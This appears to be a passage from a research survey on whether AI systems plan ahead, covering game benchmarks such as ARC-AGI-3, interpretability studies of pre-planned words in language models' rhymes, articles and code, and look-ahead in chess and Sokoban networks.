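The study shows that good play in familiar positions is poor evidence of calculation, at least for these models at low reasoning settings. It does not measure a planning horizon, because the researchers did not sort the positions by how many plies it took for the best move's advantage to appear. An illegal move is a failure to apply the rules to the current position, which a model must do before it can look ahead.

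Ying and colleagues altered games more broadly, rebuilding them in new code and letting players propose new rules for further variants. Seven models from 2025 played each of the 100 games for two minutes, as did some of the 106 human participants. The best model averaged 8.5 per cent of the human median. Scores were lowest in games that annotators had rated as demanding memory, planning or learning how the game works. The models played from screenshots and chose a second's worth of key presses at a time, so a low score in a game rated as demanding planning could come from poor vision or timing.

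### Games with undisclosed rules

Some tests go further and withhold the rules, so a player cannot rely on a memorised strategy and has to learn the transition function by experiment. But one score may then combine exploring, learning and planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) addresses this by running its text games both with and without the rules provided. If a model wins only when it has the rules, it has trouble discovering them.

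*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, which separates the parts differently. Its 43 small grid worlds have rules for things like growing plants or building sandcastles. The player first explores a world for as long as it likes, without a goal or points. It then faces one of three tasks: pick the right picture for a hidden part of the grid, notice when a rule has changed, or bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

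The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 39.9 per cent overall, compared with 27.5 per cent for o3, the best of the earlier models. It scored 44.2 per cent on the hidden part, 19.8 on the changed rule and 55.8 on planning. The hidden-part task has six options, so 44.2 per cent is a skill of about 0.33 after correction for guessing. The human score of 90.2 per cent is higher than a typical person's, because Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem, whereas each model had one attempt.

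Much of the gap arose before any planning began. People often reset a world and repeated nearly the same actions, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. Claude Sonnet 4 never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. But exploration doesn't explain the whole gap, because an accurate transition function is of little use to an agent that can't search it well. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world, and it still did significantly worse than the human baseline on all three tasks.

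ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of this type, and its scores have changed the most. It belongs to a series of abstract-reasoning puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers up to seven kinds of action, with no instructions or stated goal. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, and kept a game only if at least two of ten people finished it on their first encounter. They keep 110 of the 135 games private.

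The score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, then squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent. Thinking does not count as an action, so a player who works out consequences before acting will tend to score higher than one who relies on blind trial and error.

In March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize lists these later results:

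| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Many smaller models still score in single digits. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, reached 2.82 per cent.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize now reports results under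 two sets of conditions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when the system also preserved its reasoning. Memory accounts for a large part of the final score, but even the result under the stricter condition is a large improvement over March.

Perception may have held back some earlier models. *DiG-bench* also describes five text games, separate from the benchmark, that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, but scored 0.4 per cent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in March. The comparison is loose, because the semi-private games are harder than the public ones and some of their logic is inherently spatial. The foundation had argued that perception was not the limit. In a variant of one game, Claude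 Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent when it used software that researchers had built around a few public games, although it received the same screen. The same software made no difference in another game. The text-game and software results are both compatible with a model that can read the grid but spends much of its effort doing so.

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is better evidence of look-ahead than its final score. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. A player trying things at random could not do that. Its notes included the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and planned sequences of steps, such as extending one part of a mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. In a separate trial with a code interpreter, it wrote its own maze solvers and search programs, and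 ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Keeping games private prevents models from memorising solutions, but models may still have practised on similar games. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The scores also don't show how many actions ahead a model looked. The foundation could help measure this with the graphs it already builds to check its levels, which map the states a player can reach and the actions that connect them. Where a graph is complete, an experimenter could select positions in which only one first action still allows a win within d actions, and find the value of d at which models begin to choose wrongly.

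## Do language models prepare later words before writing them?

The games and puzzles above test look-ahead through the moves a model makes. Ordinary writing has no moves to score, and the finished text can't show whether a model that wrote "an" had already selected the word "accountant". Researchers therefore look for evidence in the model's hidden states.

### Reading later words from present hidden states

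Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to recover the tokens two or more places ahead from single hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, the recovered tokens matched the model's own later predictions more than 48 per cent of the time. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) applied the idea to whole answers. Its probes used the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict properties of the coming response, such as its length. The paper treats any non-trivial success as evidence of "response planning".

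A model has not necessarily planned a later word just because a probe can predict that word from the model's internal state. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could find the number ten places ahead by adding 20 to the current one, but the model needs no plan to keep counting.

They also ran a version of the response-planning experiment, in which they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. They then copied that token's hidden states, at all layers, from one prompt into another. In every model they patched, the first prompt's animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time,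 and the second prompt's animal usually stayed. This is evidence against a plan stored at that token, but it doesn't rule out one stored elsewhere, because the rest of the prompt was unchanged and the model could have arrived at the same animal from the opening sentence.

In general text, even the information that probes can read about later words fades quickly. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict later tokens in three large models' continuations of ordinary passages. The probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

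### Computing for later and reusing what helps now

A hidden state can help predict later tokens even if the network did not compute it for them. In the walks through three rooms, a network needs the current room to predict the next letter, and knowing that room also helps with the letters after that. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such by-products breadcrumbs. Suppose instead that every tenth token gave the number of visits to room C so far. A running count would not help predict the next letter, so a network that kept one would be computing it only to predict a later token. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching.

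Ordinary training can reward pre-caching. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at token j, and θ_i the network's weights as it uses them at token i. Training updates the weights using the sum of the gradients ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i over all i ≤ j. The terms with i < j change the work done at an earlier token to reduce a later error. Wu and colleagues trained a model without these terms, a method they call myopic training, and compared its error with that of an ordinary model. The difference is the myopia gap.

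The first experiment used a task that requires pre-caching. A two-layer network received a random number x at each position. With probability p, it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is too much for such a small network to compute all at once. Otherwise, it only had to repeat the current number. Ordinary networks learned to compute each sine as its number arrived, even with p = 0.01, when there was a 90 per cent chance that the sine would never be needed. The ordinary network's error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

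The gap was much smaller for language. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a cross-entropy of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, roughly equivalent to choosing among 27 and 30 equally likely tokens. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, equivalent to about 206 tokens. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore came from breadcrumbs. The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues no longer call it negligible for the largest ones. The Pythia models had already received ordinary training before the experiment, so the comparison is less clean than for GPT-2.

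An average over all tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them, such as rhymes. However, a network can pre-cache without planning. If it stores a sine value for later use, it has prepared a number, but it has not chosen a later output and selected earlier ones that lead to it.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model plans for a word or concept if it holds a representation of it that meets two conditions:

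- forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word or concept at least two tokens later;
- backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

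To find such representations, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express part of a layer's computation as a long list of features. Nearly all of the features are zero for any given input, and ideally each one responds to a single concept, such as accounting. The researchers traced which features increase which others and used these links to draw a diagram of the computation, called a circuit.

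### "An accountant"

After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before it names the profession. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3. Recall is the share of cases needing an article in which the model chose it:

| Parameters | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Features for the coming noun, in "an" cases |
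|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | above 80% | 0% | few |
| 4 and 8 billion | above 80% | intermediate, rising with size | many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | above 80% | above 80% | many in both cases |

The smallest models always wrote "a", although they could name the intended noun fairly often when the researchers supplied the correct article. A second task showed the same failure more clearly. Given a prompt saying that four of five dogs had left, small models continued with "there are 1 dog". They subtracted correctly but did not use the result to choose the verb.

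In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that raise the probability of "an". When the researchers set the noun features to zero in cases the model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the noun features by five in cases it had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the noun features had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because a model can write the more common article by default.

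Features for a noun such as "accountant" promote "an" mostly through separate features for the article, rather than directly, as they could if they happened to point in a similar direction to the output vector for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped. A network might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the planned number also determines the verb.

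The ability does not carry over to every similar task. With Spanish nouns, recall of the feminine article "la" never exceeded 60 per cent, and the interventions did little because few noun features were active. With Chinese measure words, which vary with the noun they precede, swapping features between sentences produced the expected word in up to 52 per cent of cases. These results suggest, as the authors conclude, that models learn separate mechanisms for common tasks rather than one general planner.

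In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues report planning in smaller models. They gave 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions that suggested a particular noun, such as "eye" or "heart". For each of two nouns, they averaged the model's hidden states at the question mark. They then steered the model by adding a scaled version of the difference between the two averages while it processed a new question. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" changed the article as well as the answer.

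The steering experiment provides causal evidence, but it doesn't separate the effect of the noun from that of its article. The questions that suggest "heart" also tend to produce answers with "a", so the average may contain information about both words. Hanna and Ameisen's intervention targets features for the noun and checks the route from them to the article, so it is better evidence that a model uses the noun to choose the article. The smaller models in the steering experiment may have prepared both words without using one to choose the other.

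### The rabbit and the line break

An article comes just before its noun, so a model's choice of article can't show whether it plans many words ahead. A rhyming couplet allows a longer test, because the first line restricts the last word of the second line but leaves the words in between fairly free.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

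Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting features for "green" made it end the line with "green", even though that doesn't rhyme. The "habit" result is more informative because the words before the rhyme changed too, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit. This example therefore meets both conditions for latent planning. However, the published evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, and Maar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

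Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and the researchers found none that had shaped the earlier words. A model can thus improvise a good rhyme, here by combining the sound of "grab it" with the sense of compulsion in "had to" at the end of the line.

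### Couplets in larger open models

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent with a full rhyme. Its circuits suggested that it prepared little before beginning the second line. Near the end of that line, some features responded to the approaching line break, and the network then retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line. When the researchers boosted those features early in the second line, most of the models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon.

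The researchers then tested both conditions by steering the models. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The steering also changed words in the middle of the second line, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the steering still on, a model was as likely to end on the new rhyme after its original words as after the altered ones. With the steering off, it returned to the original rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, even after the altered words.

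The 14-billion-parameter model showed some planning for short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this in ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". At best, about 10 per cent of its outputs contained the word, remained coherent and had a suitable lead-up.

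Ma and Rui tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict a rhyme, and whether changing them changes the rhyme. They trained probes on hidden states at different positions to predict the last word of the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break did much better than one at the first word of the second line. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, they patched from a line ending in "fear" into one ending in "fright" and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear".

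| Model | Rhyme readable at the line break | Most rhymes redirected by patching the line break | Most rhymes redirected by patching the last word of the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | 63% | high in early layers, then falls sharply |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | near zero | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | near zero | 86% |

The 63 per cent comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78. As a check, steering vectors computed from many more lines redirected 85 to 95 per cent of rhymes at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and again almost none in the other two models. The difference between the models is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 63 per cent.

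In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme shifts from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens. Changing only the rhyme information passing through these heads redirected 57 per cent of rhymes. In the other models, the line break may collect information about the preceding word that no later step uses, which would explain why a probe succeeds there but a patch fails.

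Even the positive result does not show whether the second condition holds, because Ma and Rui counted which rhyme the model produced and did not test whether the words before it had become more suitable. The example prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, so the patch could affect only the words after them. A redirected rhyme also does not show that the model had already chosen "appear", because at the line break the model might have stored only the sound to match.

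Maar and colleagues tested whether the words leading up to a rhyme already favour it. They took second lines that models had written, removed the last word and the entire first line, and asked the model that had written each line to supply the missing word. After "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, a model may write "trick" even though nothing in the prompt indicates that the line has to rhyme with "brick". All 23 models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a different rhyme favoured that rhyme about as strongly.

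This seems to contradict the Qwen-3 result, but the methods differ. The regeneration test counts any help from the second line, including help from its last two or three words. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect mattered mainly towards the end of the line. In four examples the researchers examined closely, the original and steered versions diverged two to five words before the end. A model could do this by looking back at the first line when the second is already half written.

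The results also depend on where the researchers steered the models. Steering on the last word of the first line affected all 23 models, but it would also affect a model that didn't plan ahead and used that word only when choosing the rhyme. Steering at the line break is a better test because the break has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The claim that planning begins at 1 billion parameters therefore holds if planning means some preparation of the words leading up to the rhyme, but not if it means choosing the rhyme before the line begins.

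### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani and colleagues proposed a way to find planning without deciding in advance how far ahead to look. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it promotes that token and if suppressing the feature early has three effects: the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token no longer appears. If the feature matters only immediately before the later token, the model counts as improvising. The researchers excluded cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or where suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

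The researchers applied these rules to the first 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved correctly. They classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. One problem required sorting pairs by their second value. The model wrote a comma and then a sorting rule that ended in the index "1", eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

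The base version, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one problem, it had features for two competing continuations, and suppressing the features for the wrong continuation produced the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model choose between plans it can already form.

The labels given to individual features are less certain than the results of the couplet interventions. The paper acknowledges that some features promoted one relevant token along with several unrelated ones. The earliest feature in the sorting example was in the first layer, where the network had processed little of the problem, so suppressing it may have disturbed more than a plan to write "1".

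### Horizon measured by shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's processing of the prompt has in common with its later decisions. They trained small transformers on several tasks and compressed the hidden states for the prompt into a single code, A. They gave the final hidden state before each later token a code of its own, B. The mutual information between the codes is

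I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if knowing A says nothing about B. If A always determines which of four equally likely values B takes, it is 2 bits.

For sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. The result was different for path-finding, in which each prompt listed a graph's connections and the model wrote a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On routes with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second node than with the first, as it might if the network worked backwards from the goal. On routes with four intermediate nodes, the shared information remained fairly high throughout.

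The encoding of the prompt also contained information about correct routes that the model did not write. For shorter routes, a model with ordinary next-token training had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about a decoy. For longer routes, the ratio was 1.45, and the model's accuracy fell from 92 to 60 per cent.

These figures show that the horizon depends on the task, but they do not measure planning. The counting model would also score highly, because its first number determines all the others. In path-finding, the prompt's hidden states include the graph, which restricts the later nodes whether or not the network has worked out a route. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons within a task. They also did not change the prompt's hidden states to see whether the route changed.

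### The horizon in tokens

The interventions give these distances from a representation to the word it affects:

| Task and model | Distance | Effect on the words in between |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun, Qwen-3 14B | 2 tokens | changes the article |
| Couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 7 tokens | changes the lead-up in a few published examples |
| Couplet, Gemma-3-27B | about 8 tokens | makes the lead-up favour the rhyme, perhaps mainly near the end |
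| Sorting program, Gemma-2-2B | 8 tokens | changes the code, though the feature's meaning is uncertain |

The evidence suggests that a 14-billion-parameter model plans two tokens ahead for familiar grammatical choices, and that language models plan about seven or eight tokens ahead in some couplets and possibly some code. It does not show that they generally choose words that far ahead. In Qwen-3 14B, planning several tokens ahead was rare even in couplets, where it would be useful.

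The second line of a couplet is only about eight tokens long, so tests on couplets can't show whether models plan further ahead than that. Tests with longer lines, or with a word that must appear at the end of a paragraph, could. The open models tested had at most 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so models of late 2026 may plan further ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why the type of training could affect planning. In ordinary pre-training, the network is given the correct next token even if it predicted the wrong one, so it never has to follow a mistaken "a" with "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, it has to continue from its mistakes, which may encourage planning more strongly.

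## Do game-playing networks compute future moves?

In a chess puzzle, the best first move often depends on a specific later move, so researchers know which future move to look for in a network's hidden states. Several of the networks studied this way are transformers, though none are language models, and all of them choose their moves without writing out intermediate steps.

### Puzzles that shallow rules get wrong

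The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network alone. In one forward pass through 15 layers, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so each square has its own hidden state at each layer. The last step rates a move using only the hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves in the hidden states of the squares those moves involve.

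The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play for both sides. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because shallow rules might be enough to solve those. They also discarded the puzzles that the full network failed, since it might not represent the right line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

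In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. These studies count each player's move separately, so the rook's move is the third, two plies after the first. A player who looked only at the next ply would see White giving away a knight.

### The square of the third move

For activation patching, the researchers needed pairs of similar positions. They made small random changes to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, and kept changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time, at one layer, from the altered position into the original, and measured how much this changed the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

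Patching the target square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers patched the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. In the example, the choice of the knight move depends heavily on the network's representation of h4, where the rook arrives two plies later.

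In later layers, the target square of the first move matters most. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information to that square from the target square of the third move. The head has 4,096 attention weights for each board position, one for every pair of squares. When the researchers set only the weight linking these two squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

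Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether these heads help the network work out what a piece will do after it arrives on a square, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from that move's target square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

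Finally, a simple probe on Leela's network, given the target square of the first move, identified the target square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The test used only puzzles that Leela solves and that have one best line, so accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

These results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than Leela's playing strength is. Leela has a Lichess rating above 2600, but a large enough collection of rules about the present position might play as well. The experiments connect the first move to a specific later one. If Leela chose the knight move only because sacrifices near a king often work, there would be no reason for h4 to matter more than other squares, or for rook heads to matter more than bishop heads.

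However, the evidence comes from a narrow set of positions. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, up from 47 per cent before selection, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several.

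### Later moves and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the starting player's third and fourth. Probe accuracy fell with each later move by that player, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than that of a probe on a random network. Patching the target square of the fifth move had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. The effect for the seventh was small. Cruz puts the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

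The same head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move and, in a few types of puzzle, from the seventh. It responded mainly to a pattern of squares, early or late in the line, in which the opponent replies on the square where a piece has just landed and the player then moves elsewhere. But it mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in the rest.

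To study how Leela chooses between lines of play, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which it gave each of two first moves at least a 30 per cent chance and had a clear continuation for both. Only 609 qualified. Disrupting the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability Leela gave to the first move of the other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, but they suggest that the network evaluates a line partly by its later moves.

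Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves largely in parallel. They broke its computation into features and listed the 100 that most affected each of the top two moves. On average, the two lists overlapped by 7 per cent. They also tested how well the network solves puzzles without a search program:

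| Puzzle | Plies up to checkmate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 89.0% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.6% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 70.7% |

The decline is gentler than in Cruz's probes, which used an older Leela network. The two results are compatible, because a player can find the first move of a long mating attack just because the check looks strong, without foreseeing the mate. The table therefore does not show that the network looks nine plies ahead.

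### Winning lines that the network abandons

A network can also compute a winning line and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen had it stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final layer did not.

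An earlier layer might rank the correct move first just because it is a check or a capture. More than three quarters of the correct moves were checks, a similar share were captures, and the early and middle layers tend to favour both. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. The target square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. They also selected cases in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was still first just before the last layer. Cutting the single link in the layer-12 head removed the correct move from first place in 30 per cent of these cases. Look-ahead therefore contributed to at least some of the abandoned solutions.

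The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the abandoned puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers found that the late layers increasingly favoured moves that made the player's own king safer or reduced the opponent's threats. When they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the abandoned puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change added 519 solutions and lost 129.

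The steering result supports the idea that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. But with steering, the network also solved about a third of the separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than recover answers the network had already found. It may simply make the network play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles.

The training objective does not explain the failure. Leela is trained to match the output of a search program, and when the researchers ran that search on the abandoned puzzles, it put an average of 93 per cent of the weight on the correct move. The preference for safety probably suits the games the network trained on and carries over to unusual positions where it does harm.

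Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network. White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. When they switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91 per cent. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that a network did not detect the right one.

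### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps its hidden states from one step of the game to the next. It updates them three times before each action.

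Researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better when given the network's hidden states than when given the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes, when an obvious route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one that worked.

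The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. To the hidden states, they added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding random vectors of similar size:

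| Layer edited | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Because the edit specified only the start of the long route, the network had to complete the rest itself.

Extra computation improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the network's hidden states predicted its later route more and more accurately. During training, the network began to solve more levels with this extra time around the same time that its plans became readable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. The paper also found that the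 network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and that training rewarded this habit.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from that network's weights. Parts of its hidden states act as maps, each marking the squares where a box or the player will move in one direction. One set of weights extends a marked route one square at a time. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values, and the same weights spread these back along the route, erasing it so that another can take its place. When the researchers cleared the memory of the 59 maps that hold routes, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Clearing 37 other parts of the hidden states reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

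The weights that extend a route encode how a push changes a box's position, so they contain part of the transition function, even though nobody trained the network to predict states. The researchers also used their account to predict what would help on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

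### Search results stored as recognition

A network might play well by recognising patterns that store the results of an earlier search, much as a player might rely on a ready-made tic-tac-toe table. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play this way. Planning is "amortised" when most of the computation for the search happens before play begins.

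In one study, Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, scored every legal move in positions from 10 million games, producing 15.3 billion scores. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these scores. During play, it scores each legal move and picks the best, with no search program. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, about grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it cannot have memorised most of them.

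In winning positions, the network sometimes chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. This looks like pattern recognition without planning, but the training data also explain it. Ruoss and colleagues had given every forced win the same value of 100 per cent, so training did not favour shorter wins, and the network's input did not include its earlier moves.

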